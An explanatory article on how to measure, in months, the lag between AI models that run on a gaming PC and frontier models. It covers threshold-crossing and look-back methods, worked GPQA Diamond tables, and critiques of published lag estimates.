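# How to measure, in months, how far locally runnable AI models lag behind the frontier

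## What a lag in months compares

The strongest AI models run in data centres, while weaker models can run on a home computer with a good graphics card. The weaker models keep improving, and the best of them eventually do as well on tests as the leading models once did. The lag is the time between those two results, usually stated in months.

A common version of the claim is that a gaming PC can now run what was the best AI in the world 6 to 12 months ago. One source is an August 2025 analysis by Venkat Somala and Luke Emberson for Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI progress. Their hardware was a single Nvidia RTX 5090, a top gaming card that then cost under $2,500. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* lists the analysis among the organisation's most popular work of that year.

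Measuring the lag requires deciding which models count as locally runnable, which test ranks them, which model was the best and since when, and how to convert two sets of scores into months. Reasonable people decide these things differently, and their answers differ by months.

### Models, weights and graphics cards

A language model is a huge collection of numbers, called parameters or weights. Training adjusts billions or trillions of these numbers until the model predicts text well (Krywko, 2026, *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*). Anyone who has the weights and a big enough machine can run the model. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their best models on private servers and sell access to the models, which are therefore called closed. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. Many writers call these models "open source", but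 strictly the term also requires enough code and information for outsiders to study and modify the system.

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a scoring rule, and the score is often the percentage that a model gets right. The frontier model is the model with the highest score on the chosen benchmark at a given date, and it is usually closed. The frontier model for coding can therefore come from a different company than the one for mathematics.

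The GPU (graphics processing unit) is the chip on a graphics card. Engineers designed it to draw games, but it also suits the mass multiplication that language models need. The card has its own fast memory, called VRAM, with 24 GB on Nvidia's RTX 4090 and 32 GB on the RTX 5090. Memory is the first limit for a home computer. A model runs well when its parameters fit in VRAM, because the chip has to go through them again for every token (a word or piece of a word) it produces, and fetching them from elsewhere is much slower.

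Quantization lets larger models fit within that limit by storing each parameter in fewer bits, typically 4 instead of the original 16. This cuts the memory needed to roughly a quarter but somewhat reduces quality. For example, Qwen3.8-27B is an open-weight model with 27 billion parameters, released in August 2026. *Qwen3.8-27B requirements* (Popular AI, 2026) finds a 24 GB card enough at 4 bits but recommends a 72 GB workstation card for the full 16 bits. The model therefore counts as one for a gaming PC only if one accepts the 4-bit copy.

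Many large models are mixture-of-experts (MoE) models, which divide most of their parameters into blocks called experts and use only a few of these for each token. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, activates 16 of its 896 main experts at a time, so it uses only about 100 billion of its 2.8 trillion parameters for each token. This reduces the computation needed but not the memory. The next token may need different experts, so all of them have to stay loaded, as the chip maker AMD (2026) points out in its guide to running Kimi K3.

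Here, a local model is an open-weight model that runs within a stated hardware limit, such as one or two consumer GPUs. The definition includes the limit because "local" would otherwise mean only that the model can be downloaded.

### Two staircases

On a chart with benchmark score on the vertical axis and release date on the horizontal, the best frontier score to date forms a rising staircase. The line stays flat until a company releases a better model, then jumps. It never falls, because an old model does not get worse when a new one appears. The best local models form a second staircase, lower and further to the right.

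You can measure the distance between the staircases vertically or horizontally. The vertical distance from the local staircase up to the frontier staircase on a given day is the score gap, measured in points. The horizontal distance from the local staircase back to the day the frontier first reached that height is the lag, measured in days or months. While neither side releases anything, the score gap stays the same and the lag measured from today grows by a day every day.

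The machine-learning researcher Raschka (2026) drew such a chart for open-weight models of any size in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* and measured both the score gap and the lag for 3 December 2026. On an index from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, the leading closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368 and the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337. The score gap was 31 points, and the lag was 93 days, the time since a closed model had reached Kimi K3.1 Pro's level. Earlier that year, in June, the GitHub user yaroslavvb (2026) made both measurements in *How far behind is open-source AI?* with another Artificial Analysis index. The open-weight GLM-5.2 scored 51, level with a closed model from 3.4 months earlier, while the leading closed score was 60.

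The word "gap" can mean a lag in months or a difference in points. In yaroslavvb's usage it means the 3.4 months, while Epoch AI uses it for both, sometimes calling the lag a "time gap". A headline about a closing gap could refer to either, and one can shrink without the other shrinking.

The lag depends on how fast frontier scores have been rising, which the score gap alone does not show. Suppose a new frontier model comes out every three months. In one hypothetical case, each release raises the top score by 6 points, and in another, by 12. In both cases, the best frontier model scores 80 on 1 October and the best local model scores 68.

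| Date | Frontier score, slow progress | Frontier score, fast progress |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 January | 62 | 44 |
| 1 April | 68 | 56 |
| 1 July | 74 | 68 |
| 1 October | 80 | 80 |
| Score gap on 1 October | 12 points | 12 points |
| Lag on 1 October | 6 months | 3 months |

The owner of a gaming PC has the same model in both worlds, and it scores 12 points below the best model in each, but the lag is half as long in the fast world. If local models in the fast world were six months behind, as they are in the slow one, the best of them would score 56 and the gap would be 24 points. The same lag in months therefore leaves home users further behind in points when progress is faster.

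Real progress has changed speed by about this much. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number, Epoch AI finds that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models came out. These models work through a problem at length before they answer. Models without this ability have gained only 6 points a year. From January to May 2026, Epoch AI measured an average gap of 8 points between closed and open-weight models. That gap equals about seven months of progress at 14 points a year, or sixteen months at 6 points a year.

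Epoch AI's published lag for the same period is four months, not seven. Most of the difference comes from how Epoch AI treats ties. It counts an open-weight model as having caught up with an earlier frontier model unless the earlier model is better by a statistically significant margin. Requiring the open-weight model's estimated score to be higher gives a lag of six months on the same data.

### Local models are not the same as open-weight models

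Most published figures cover open-weight models of any size. These include Raschka's 93 days, Epoch AI's four months, and an earlier Epoch AI estimate, from October 2025, of three months on average. The Tom's Hardware headline *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, from an article on a Mozilla report, is typical of how such numbers reach the public. A reader with a gaming PC could easily take it to mean that the models their PC can run are four months behind.

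The lag of open-weight models is not the lag of locally runnable ones, because the open-weight models that set these records are enormous. Kimi K3's files take up 1.56 TB by AMD's count, and AMD spreads them over eight data-centre GPUs with 288 GiB of memory each. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) recommends systems with 64 or more accelerators. Holding the weights alone would take 49 RTX 5090 cards. Quantization offers no easy further saving, since Moonshot AI already ships most of the weights at 4 bits. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* puts the successor, the open-weight leader on Raschka's chart, in the same class of about three trillion parameters. Qwen3.8-27B, which fits on a gaming card, has about a hundredth as many.

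Every local model is an open-weight model, but few of the best open-weight models are local. On the same test, on the same day and by the same definition, the local lag must therefore be at least as long as the open-weight lag. Published figures sometimes seem to contradict this. Somala and Emberson's 2025 analysis compares a lag of 6 to 12 months for models that run on one consumer GPU with an older Epoch AI estimate of 5 to 22 months for open-weight models of any size. The top of the older range is much higher, but small models had not overtaken large ones. The two ranges come from separate studies, so their ends are not directly comparable. For the same reason, subtracting the 2026 open-weight lag of four months from the 2025 local lag of 6 to 12 months does not show how much lag running a model at home adds.

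Which of the two lags matters depends on who is asking. The open-weight lag matters to a company that can rent a rack of servers and to anyone worried about well-funded attackers. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 finding that the best open-weight model at cyber tasks matched closed models from 6 to 7 months earlier. For someone who wants to keep private documents on their own desktop computer, that figure is at best a lower bound on the lag.

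### Why people want months, and what fixes the number

A 9-point gap on one index cannot be compared with a 31-point gap on another, because the points are different units. Lags in months at least seem comparable across indices. For example, a lag of 3.4 months on one index in June is close to a lag of 93 days on another in December.

The bigger attraction of a lag in months is that people can plan around it. If a frontier model does something useful today and the local lag is nine months, a gaming PC should be able to do it in about nine months, and a buyer can decide whether to wait. In a talk written up by AI Engineer (2026), Ahmad Osman forecast that a future, more efficient model will match GLM-5.2 on a single RTX 5090 in roughly 18 months, by late 2027. Osman calls this conservative, and it is longer than the popular claim would suggest. Because yaroslavvb matched GLM-5.2 with GPT-5.4,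 a closed model released in March 2026, late 2027 would mean a local lag of about 20 months. A lag of 6 to 12 months would put the same event between September 2026 and March 2027.

A forecast that gives a date can also be plainly wrong. In June 2026, *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (Dborin, 2026) fitted a line to the shrinking open-weight lag on one Artificial Analysis index, which reached zero on 3 December. Dborin did not put much faith in this result, because the average lag over 18 benchmarks had stayed flat at just under five months. On 3 December, Raschka measured a lag of 93 days.

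Four choices settle what a figure in months means, and a figure that leaves any of them open is hard to use.

1. The definition of lag. One can fix a score in advance and time how long each side takes to reach it. One can instead take today's best local model and look back to when the frontier was at its level, or fit a trend line to each group and measure the distance between the lines.

2. The frontier model and the date to count from. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, which would make the true lag longer. Open-weight releases have a similar ambiguity on a smaller scale: Moonshot AI unveiled Kimi K3 in mid-July 2026, about ten days before anyone could download it.

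3. The test. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, puts open-weight models 4 to 6 months behind on tests whose questions are public and 8 to 10 months behind on tests whose questions are private.

4. The hardware limit. Somala and Emberson allowed models of up to 28 billion parameters for the RTX 4090 and up to 40 billion for the RTX 5090. A second card would admit larger models, and so would some patience with a model that spills over into the computer's ordinary memory. With everything else held fixed, a looser limit can shorten the lag or leave it alone but cannot lengthen it, since every model that fitted before still fits.

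## Lag as the time between two threshold crossings

One way to measure the horizontal distance between the two staircases is to draw a level line across the chart and note when each staircase first reaches it. Choose a score *s* before looking at the models. Find the release date of the first frontier model to score *s* or more, then the release date of the first local model to do the same. The threshold-crossing lag is the difference:

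lag(*s*) = first local date at *s* − first frontier date at *s*

Repeating this for several threshold scores gives several lags, which one can list, plot or average. The thresholds have to be fixed in advance because lags on a single test can differ by a factor of four, so someone choosing a threshold afterwards could choose one that gives the lag they want.

The method uses only the order of the scores and the release dates, so it doesn't assume that progress follows any particular curve. Converting the percentages and thresholds to another scale that preserves their order would leave every lag unchanged.

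### A worked example on GPQA Diamond

GPQA Diamond is a set of 198 hard multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics. According to Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark*, experts with PhDs get 65% right, and skilled non-experts get 34% even with web access. Somala and Emberson published the scores behind their August 2025 analysis for Epoch AI, so anyone can count the threshold crossings in them.

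Their size limit rises from 28 billion to 40 billion parameters with the RTX 5090, which went on sale on 30 January 2025 (NVIDIA, *Blackwell GeForce RTX 50 Series Opens New World of AI Computer Graphics*, 2025). In the table below, a model counts as local if it met the limit in force on its release date.

| Threshold | First frontier model | First local model | Lag in months |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
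| 40% | GPT-4 Preview (42.0), 6 Nov 2023 | Phi-4 (57.5), 12 Dec 2024 | 13.2 |
| 45% | Claude 3 Opus (47.0), 29 Feb 2024 | Phi-4 | 9.4 |
| 50% | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (54.0), 20 June 2024 | Phi-4 | 5.7 |
| 55% | o1-mini (62.0), 12 Sept 2024 | Phi-4 | 3.0 |
| 60% | o1-mini | s1.1-32B (63.6), 11 Feb 2025 | 5.0 |
| 65% | o1 (75.0), 5 Dec 2024 | EXAONE Deep 32B (66.1), 19 March 2025 | 3.4 |
| 70% | o1 | EXAONE 4.0 32B (74.0), 15 July 2025 | 7.3 |
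| 75% | o1 | none by 5 Aug 2025 | more than 8.0 |
| 80% | Gemini 2.5 Pro (84.0), 25 March 2025 | none by 5 Aug 2025 | more than 4.4 |
| 85% | Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview (85.0), 5 June 2025 | none by 5 Aug 2025 | more than 2.0 |

The seven completed lags average 6.7 months, close to the 7.4 months that Epoch AI got by fitting trend lines to the same scores. But the individual lags range from 3.0 to 13.2 months, and four of them ended on the day Microsoft released Phi-4. Phi-4 scored 57.5%, while the best earlier local model in the table had scored 38%.

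Phi-4 was three months behind the frontier, which had reached its level with o1-mini. But the four gaps it closed had lasted 7.8 months on average, because frontier models older than o1-mini had opened three of them, including the one at 40% more than a year earlier. A threshold-crossing lag measures how long a gap stayed open, which can be much longer than the time between the model that closes the gap and the first frontier model to reach that model's level.

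The hardware limit also has a small effect on the lags in the table. DeepSeek released R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, a 33-billion-parameter model, on 22 January 2025, eight days before the RTX 5090 went on sale. It scored 62% but exceeded the limit at the time, which was still 28 billion parameters. Counting it from its release would cut the lag at the 60% threshold from 5.0 months to 4.3, and counting it from the day the card went on sale would cut the lag to 4.6.

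### Gaps that are still open

The table ends in August 2025 with three thresholds that have a frontier date but no local date. By then the gap at 75% had lasted 8.0 months, but its final length was still unknown, so statisticians would call it censored.

Leaving out the open gaps understates the lag, because long gaps are the most likely to still be open when the data end. Design for Online's *Qwen3.5-27B* lists a later score of 84.2%, measured by Artificial Analysis, for a 27-billion-parameter model released on 25 February 2026. The gap at 75% therefore closed within 14.7 months, and the gap at 80% within 11.1 months. Including both raises the average from 6.7 months to 8.1.

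These are upper limits, since another local model may have reached the threshold sooner. One candidate is the 30-billion-parameter GLM-4.7-Flash. Unsloth's *GLM-4.7-Flash-NVFP4* reproduces a developer's score of 75.2% for this model.

The Kaplan–Meier estimator can account for gaps that are still open. Medical researchers use it when some patients are still alive at the end of a trial, because it keeps each unfinished case in the count for as long as anyone observed it. The median of the seven completed lags is 5.7 months. Applying the estimator to all ten rows, with only what was known in August 2025, gives a median of 7.3 months. This moves the answer in the right direction, but ten rows are few, and the estimator assumes that the open gaps are otherwise like the closed ones, which may not hold when the open ones are all at the hardest levels.

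A gap that has not yet closed can also be evidence, because its current age is a lower bound on the lag. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* uses such a gap on WeirdML, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning programming tasks. Open-weight models had needed more than a year to match GPT-4 there. Eleven months after o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model, none had matched the advance that it and o1 had made. The post tentatively concludes that the lag was not shrinking.

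### Which date a gap belongs to

Each completed lag has a start date and an end date, and a chart of lags over time has to use one of them. For example, o1 reached the 70% threshold in December 2024, and the local model EXAONE 4.0 32B reached it in July 2025. The chart could show local models as 7.3 months behind in either December or July.

Dating the gap to December makes the lag forward-looking. It measures how long after a frontier model's release a buyer would have to wait to run something as good at home. This lag can't be measured until a local model catches up. In August 2025, no frontier model released after o1 had a known forward-looking lag on this test, because no local model had yet reached a level that those releases were the first to pass. A forward-looking chart that shows only completed gaps also bends downwards at its right-hand edge, because the only recent gaps with a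 known length are the ones that closed quickly.

Dating the lag to July, when the gap closed, is the backward-looking choice. It shows how old the gaps were when the latest local models closed them, which can be measured immediately. It also treats every period alike, because the chart shows only the gaps that closed at each date, so readers can fairly compare July 2025 with July 2024.

However, backward-looking dating can miss a growing lag. If local models stop improving, they cross no new thresholds, so the chart gains no points and stays at its last value. After July 2025, the latest backward-looking lag on GPQA Diamond stayed at 7.3 months while the open gap at 75% grew past 8 months. A backward-looking chart is safer to read with the ages of the open gaps printed next to it.

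A lag measured from past releases also doesn't predict future lags by itself. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that two open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well at cyber tasks as closed models released 4 to 7 months before them. But two closed models had made unusually large jumps in April 2026, and AISI warned that its result did not predict whether open-weight models would repeat them.

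### Seventeen benchmarks at once

The AI researcher Håvard Tveit Ihle posted the largest count of crossings, *How far behind are open models*, on the forum LessWrong in May 2026. It covers open-weight models of any size, so its figures are lower bounds on the lag for models that run on a gaming PC. It uses 17 benchmarks, nine with public questions and eight with private ones, and most of the scores come from Epoch AI's collection.

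For most benchmarks, the thresholds are 5 percentage points apart, starting at 5%. Each time an open-weight model is the first of its kind to cross a threshold, the study measures how many months earlier a closed model crossed it and records that lag under the open-weight model's release date. For example, o1-preview came out on 12 September 2024 and crossed several thresholds on various benchmarks. DeepSeek R1 crossed several of the same thresholds on 20 January 2025, and each of these counts as a lag of 4.3 months in January 2025.

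The study drops a threshold if some major model that was never tested on the benchmark would probably have crossed it first and changed the lag by much. If the same closed model and the same open-weight model make up the pair at several thresholds of one benchmark, the study counts only one of them. It also excludes thresholds that no open-weight model has reached yet. This leaves about 110 crossings, or six to seven per benchmark.

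The lags given earlier for May 2026, 4 to 6 months on public benchmarks and 8 to 10 on private ones, come from these crossings. On both kinds of benchmark, the lag was smallest around January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, and had grown by May 2026. The two sets share no tests but show much the same rise and fall, so the pattern is less likely to be an accident of a few benchmarks. Counting only Chinese open-weight models changes the lag little after July 2024, when Meta released Llama 3.1, but makes it notably longer before then.

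The long lags of the early period are consistent with an Epoch AI finding, reported by TIME, that the largest Llama 3.1 model took about 16 months to match the first version of GPT-4.

Why should private questions double the lag? The study's explanation is that developers of open-weight models fail to keep public benchmark questions out of their training data, or tune their models to the tests, or both. That may well be the main reason. But several of the study's own caveats would also lengthen the lag, and most of them bear on the private tests:

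- People who run private benchmarks often send their questions to outside hosting companies that promise not to keep them, rather than to the Chinese developers. Faulty hosting can quietly lower an open-weight model's score, and is hard to rule out.

- OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, one of the private mathematics tests, and has access to most of its problems. The questions of the ARC-AGI tests reach closed developers through their own servers during testing. Either could raise closed scores and start the clock too early.

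- The first model across a line has often had a bit of luck. Most benchmarks test more closed models than open-weight ones, which gives the closed side more chances to be lucky early.

Some errors in the public benchmark results have the opposite effect. For Humanity's Last Exam, a broad test of expert knowledge, every open-weight crossing relies on a score added by hand from public or self-reported sources. The study rates only six of the 17 benchmarks as fully independent and comparable, three public and three private. So the difference between public and private tests is probably real, but its size is less certain than the two ranges suggest.

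The researchers used an AI model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, to make the initial decisions about which crossings to accept. They overruled it in some cases, each time to add a crossing because they thought the model had been too cautious. They published the reasons for each decision, so a sceptic can redo the selection. That seems worth doing before relying on the recent part of the curve, because there are so few crossings per benchmark.

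One reader of the study asked why Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from January 2026, appeared ten months behind on ARC-AGI-2 when closed models released well under ten months before it had scored only slightly higher. Ihle replied with the same point made about Phi-4 above, that Kimi K2.5 was less than ten months behind but had closed a gap that was about ten months old.

### How far a single crossing can move

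Each lag depends on just two releases, so a missing model or a small error in a score can shift it by months. For example, Epoch AI's table of frontier models omits o1-preview, which was released in September 2024 and scored 73.3% on GPQA Diamond according to OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024). Adding it increases the lag at 70% from 7.3 months to 10.1, the lag at 65% from 3.4 to 6.2, and the average of the seven lags from 6.7 to 7.5. OpenAI's score may be slightly too high, since its score for o1 is 2.3 points above the one in Epoch AI's table, but o1-preview would still be above 70% if its score were 2.3 points lower.

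Epoch AI puts the standard error of its own GPQA results at about 2 to 3 points, which is large when the thresholds are only 5 points apart. Differences in test settings add more uncertainty. For the version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet released in October 2024, the developer reported 65%, while Epoch AI measured 55% over 16 runs and used 60% in the table for its analysis of gaming cards. Using the developer's score would put the frontier's crossing of the 65% threshold six weeks earlier and lengthen the lag there from 3.4 months to 4.9.

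The worst case in the table is at the 75% threshold. EXAONE 4.0 32B scored 74%. With two more correct answers, it would have reached the threshold, and the lag would have been 7.3 months. Instead, the lag may have been as long as 14.7 months.

The average lag also depends on the spacing and placement of the thresholds. In this table, thresholds at 40, 50, 60 and 70% give an average lag of 7.8 months, while thresholds at 45, 55 and 65% give 5.3. Either set could be chosen in advance, and both use the same models, scores and hardware limits. Closer spacing makes the average steadier. A threshold at every whole point from 40 to 74% gives 6.5 months, close to the 6.7 from steps of five. But those 35 thresholds add no evidence, because they still rest on six local releases. Treating them as 35 independent measurements would make the result look far more precise than it is.

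A model can also cross a fixed threshold without matching the model that crossed it first. Phi-4 closed the gap at 55% but never matched o1-mini's 62%. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026), written for the research firm SemiAnalysis, avoids this problem by using a frontier model's own score as the threshold. It averages several tests into one score and measures the lag from the release of the first important closed model of each era. By its count, open-weight models took 8.5 months to match the first o1 model, which DeepSeek did with an updated R1 in May 2025. Ihle's study counts from the same date but finds a lag about half as long for several thresholds that o1-preview crossed first. The original R1 reached them in January 2025, after 4.3 months.

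The two analyses also differ on whether the lag is shrinking. Cloutier and colleagues conclude that the catch-up time halves with each era, whereas Ihle finds that the lag has grown since January 2025. The halving claim is based on very few events. For the latest era, Cloutier and colleagues give two catch-up times, 4.8 months to match Claude Opus 4.5 and 6 months to match GPT-5.2, which scored higher on their tests. These are 56% and 71% of the previous era's 8.5 months, so only the first is close to half. Ihle's trend is based on more crossings, but it ends in May 2026, before the release of GLM-5.2, the model that matched GPT-5.2.

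Even a well-chosen set of thresholds eventually stops being able to measure new gaps between local and frontier models. The best score on GPQA Diamond is now 96.3%, and Vals AI no longer runs the test on new models because scores have saturated, according to its *GPQA Diamond* page, last updated in September 2026. Local models can still catch up to earlier frontier scores on the test, but frontier models have almost no room to improve on it.

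## Lag as the age of the frontier level matched today

A threshold-crossing lag belongs to a particular score. To say how far behind a gaming PC is today, one can start from a date instead. Take the best local model available on that day, find when the frontier first reached its score, and count the days since. This is the look-back lag:

look-back lag on day *t* = *t* − first date the frontier reached the best local score available on *t*

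The same formula measures the lag of open-weight models of any size if the best open-weight score replaces the best local score. It gives one number for each day, without requiring anyone to choose thresholds or wait for a gap to close.

Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026. By Raschka's count, the model was 64 days behind the frontier that day, because Claude Fable 5.1 had reached Kimi's score of 337 on 1 September. On 3 December, Kimi was still the best open-weight model, but its lag had grown to 93 days even though neither model had changed.

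Later frontier models do not affect this lag. On 3 December it would have been 93 days whether Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 340 or 400.

### The saw blade

The look-back lag grows by a day every day until a better local model comes out, then drops by the time the frontier took to climb from the old local score to the new one. Epoch AI finds that GPT-4 led its capabilities index (ECI) for about a year, and that the next-longest lead, o1's, lasted a little over three months. An open-weight model that raised the best local score from just below GPT-4's to just above it would therefore have cut the lag by about a year, while the same small step past o1 would have cut it by about three months.

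Some releases don't cut the lag at all. The GPQA Diamond scores from Somala and Emberson's analysis show both cases:

| Date | Event | Frontier model that first reached the local level | Look-back lag in months |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 11 Dec 2024 | day before Phi-4 | GPT-4 Preview, 6 Nov 2023, or an earlier model | at least 13.2 |
| 12 Dec 2024 | Phi-4 (57.5) | o1-mini, 12 Sept 2024 | 3.0 |
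| 10 Feb 2025 | day before s1.1-32B | o1-mini | 5.0 |
| 11 Feb 2025 | s1.1-32B (63.6) | o1, 5 Dec 2024 | 2.2 |
| 19 March 2025 | EXAONE Deep 32B (66.1) | o1 | 3.4 |
| 15 July 2025 | EXAONE 4.0 32B (74.0) | o1 | 7.3 |
| 5 Aug 2025 | end of the data | o1 | 8.0 |

Phi-4 cut the lag by at least ten months in one day. In February, s1.1-32B beat o1-mini's 62% by only 1.6 points, but that moved the comparison forward to o1 and cut the lag by almost three months. Local models gained another 10 points by July, but the lag more than tripled because it is measured from o1 for every score above 62% and up to 75%.

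The February drop is fragile because it depends on a lead of 1.6 points, which is smaller than Epoch AI's standard error on this test. The drop would also disappear if the omitted o1-preview were included, since that model scored higher than s1.1-32B and came out on the same day as o1-mini.

Unlike a backward-looking chart of threshold crossings, the look-back lag keeps growing when local progress stalls.

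### Release day, today or an average

The lag depends on the day it is measured. If each record-setting local model is *r* days behind when it comes out, and the next one arrives *g* days later, the lag climbs from *r* to about *r* + *g* between releases and averages *r* + *g*/2. The lag is lowest on release day, so a figure from that day understates the average by half the time between records.

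Kimi K3 was 95 days behind the frontier when its weights came out in late July 2026, and Kimi K3.1 Pro followed about 100 days later. If no other open-weight model passed Kimi K3 in the meantime, the lag had grown to about 195 days by 3 November and fell to 64 the next day. An estimate made that week could therefore have been about two months or more than six, depending on the day.

Most of Raschka's figures give a model's lag on the day it was released. Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind, DeepSeek-R1 130 days and Amazon Ergo 175 days. Raschka counts R1's lag from the release of o1-preview on 12 September 2024, and the result matches the 4.3 months that Ihle's study gives for the same two models.

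The two lags agree because, on the day a record-setting model comes out, its look-back lag is the threshold-crossing lag for a threshold set at its own score. Of all the thresholds that it is the first local model to cross, this one has the shortest lag, as in Phi-4's case, because the frontier passed the lower levels earlier.

Raschka uses Ergo's 175-day lag to measure American open-weight models separately. Ergo had no effect on the lag of open-weight models as a whole, because Kimi K3.1 Pro already scored 14 points higher when Amazon published Ergo's weights on 1 December. On 3 December, American open-weight models were 177 days behind, about three months further behind than the Chinese leader.

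yaroslavvb also measures from release days, and includes only models that beat every earlier open-weight model. By June 2026, 23 of 324 had done so. Their lags ranged from 2.2 months for DeepSeek V4 Pro to 9.8 months for DeepSeek V3, which came out in December 2024. R1 followed V3 by less than a month, so even two release-day figures from the same winter can be more than five months apart, although these two come from different indices.

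Averaging the lag over every day of a period avoids having to pick a single day, but the result depends on the period chosen. On the GPQA Diamond scores above, the lag averages 4.8 months from Phi-4's release to 5 August 2025. Starting two months earlier, on 12 October 2024, raises the average to at least 6.3 months, because it includes the end of the long wait before Phi-4. Keeping the original period but adding o1-preview gives 6.6 months. An average is most useful when it covers several record-setting releases and is reported with its start and end dates.

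### Epoch AI's rule for ties

Epoch AI's figure of four months for open-weight models, published in May 2026, is an average of this kind. Epoch AI calculated it in five steps:

1. Draw a new set of benchmark scores at random from the full set, with replacement, so that some scores appear several times and others not at all. Re-estimate every model's ECI score from the new set. Repeat this many times. Statisticians call the method a bootstrap, and the spread of the results shows how uncertain each score is.

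2. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, take the open-weight model with the highest ECI score so far.

3. Compare it with each past frontier model, resample by resample. If the open-weight model wins in at least 5% of the resamples, count it as having caught up.

4. Find the most recent date on which the model leading the frontier was one that the open-weight model had caught up with. The days since then are that day's lag.

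5. Average the 148 daily lags.

Step 3 compares models within each resample because a new draw can shift the whole scale. For example, the published ranges for Kimi K2.6 (148.4 to 159.3) and Gemini 3 Pro (150.8 to 161.4) mostly overlap, but part of their width comes from shifts that the two models share. Comparing them within the same resample cancels those shifts.

Step 4 in effect counts from when the first significantly better frontier model appeared, while Raschka counts from the first closed model that scored at least as high. So apart from exact ties and the different index, the two methods differ only in how they allow for uncertainty.

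That allowance can change the lag by months. Kimi K2.6 came out on 20 April 2026 with an ECI score of 151.6. The first frontier model to score higher was Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 153.5 and came out on 18 November 2025, so by the scores alone Kimi K2.6 was 5.0 months behind on release. If Gemini 3 Pro's lead of 1.9 points is too small to be significant, the count starts with GPT-5.2 Pro on 11 December, and the lag is 4.3 months. If GPT-5.2 Pro's lead of 2.6 points is also too small, the count starts with Claude Opus 4.6 on 5 February 2026, and the lag is 2.4 months.

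Over the whole period, Epoch AI gets a lag of four months with the same allowance and six months using the estimated scores alone. Using the scores alone is roughly equivalent to requiring a win in half of the resamples.

Noisier scores shorten the lag further under the 5% rule. If the difference between two models' scores follows a bell curve across resamples, with standard deviation *σ*, the weaker model scores higher in at least 5% of resamples whenever its estimated score is within 1.645*σ* of the stronger one's. Epoch AI measured frontier progress at 14 points a year, and at that rate each extra point of *σ* shortens the lag by about 1.4 months. The difference between four and six months corresponds to a *σ* of about 1.4 points.

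If Epoch AI had half as many benchmark scores, *σ* would grow to about 2 points by the usual square-root rule. The six-month lag would then shrink by 2.8 months instead of 2, leaving about 3.2. Open-weight models would appear most of a month closer to the frontier because of the missing scores.

Four months is therefore nearer the low end of the lags the data allow, and six months seems a better estimate. Epoch AI notes that unreleased closed models and weaker results on private benchmarks could make the true lag even longer.

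### Why three months and four months don't make a trend

Epoch AI reported a lag of about three months in October 2025, and it describes the May figure as slightly larger. The two studies averaged different things, so the increase does not show that open-weight models fell another month behind.

Both allow for uncertainty in a similar way. In the October study, Epoch AI counted an open-weight model as having caught up if the difference in scores was not statistically significant. By this rule, DeepSeek-V2 caught up with GPT-4 after about 14 months, although it scored 125 to GPT-4's 126.

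However, the October study averaged the horizontal distance between the two staircases over ECI levels, while the May study averaged it over days. The October figure is therefore an average of threshold-crossing lags, with an allowance for ties. This choice can change the measured lag by more than the month in question. On the GPQA Diamond scores, averaging over every whole-point level from 40 to 74% gives a lag of 6.5 months, while averaging over the days since Phi-4 gives 4.8 months.

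The periods also differ. October's average covers January 2023 to October 2025, including a stretch with no measurable lag. Until o1-mini came out, Epoch AI rated Llama 3.1 405B on par with the leading closed model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, because their scores of 128 and 130 were too close to separate. Raschka, who uses another index and does not account for uncertainty, puts the same Llama model 71 days behind at its release.

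The scores also changed between the studies. Epoch AI estimates all ECI scores together and fixes GPT-5 at 150, so new results can change the score of a model that nobody has retested. The May 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1 scored 139.6 in the October data and 142.2 in the May data, which reduced its gap to GPT-5 from 10.4 points to 7.8.

Before rounding, the October result was 3.5 months, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months. Four months is well inside that interval, so the two figures are compatible with a lag that grew, shrank or stayed the same.

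### A look-back for a 32 GB card

All of these figures cover open-weight models of any size. The same method works for models that run on a single RTX 5090, with the Progress Index, which Raschka used to compare the larger models. Artificial Analysis designed this index to keep a consistent scale over time, which the method needs to compare today's models with older ones.

Artificial Analysis' *Comparisons of Small Open Source AI Models (4B-40B)* ranks Nanbeige4.3-33B first with 306 points and Qwen3.8-27B second with 303. Nanbeige's 33 billion parameters take up about 17 GB at 4 bits, so they fit in 32 GB of VRAM. The calculation assumes the 4-bit copy keeps its score.

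The frontier date comes from Raschka's figure for Amazon Ergo. A closed model first reached 323 points on 9 June 2026, the day Artificial Analysis (2026) announced the launch of Claude Fable 5, so the frontier must have reached 306 by then. On 3 December, the best local model was therefore at least 177 days, or 5.8 months, behind. The lag was longer if another closed model had reached 306 before Fable 5.

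On the same index and the same day, open-weight models of any size were 93 days behind the frontier. Counting only models of this size thus added at least 84 days, or almost three months, to the lag.

The true local lag may be considerably longer than this minimum. Willison (2026), in *Qwen 3.8 27B scores 52 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*, put Qwen3.8-27B one point below GLM-5.2 on that index in August. In June, yaroslavvb had matched GLM-5.2 with GPT-5.4, which came out on 5 March 2026. If the two comparisons can be combined, the frontier had passed Qwen3.8-27B's level by March, and the model was at least nine months behind on 3 December. They may not be compatible, because GLM-5.2 had 51 points in June and 53 in August, so the scores may come from different versions of the index.

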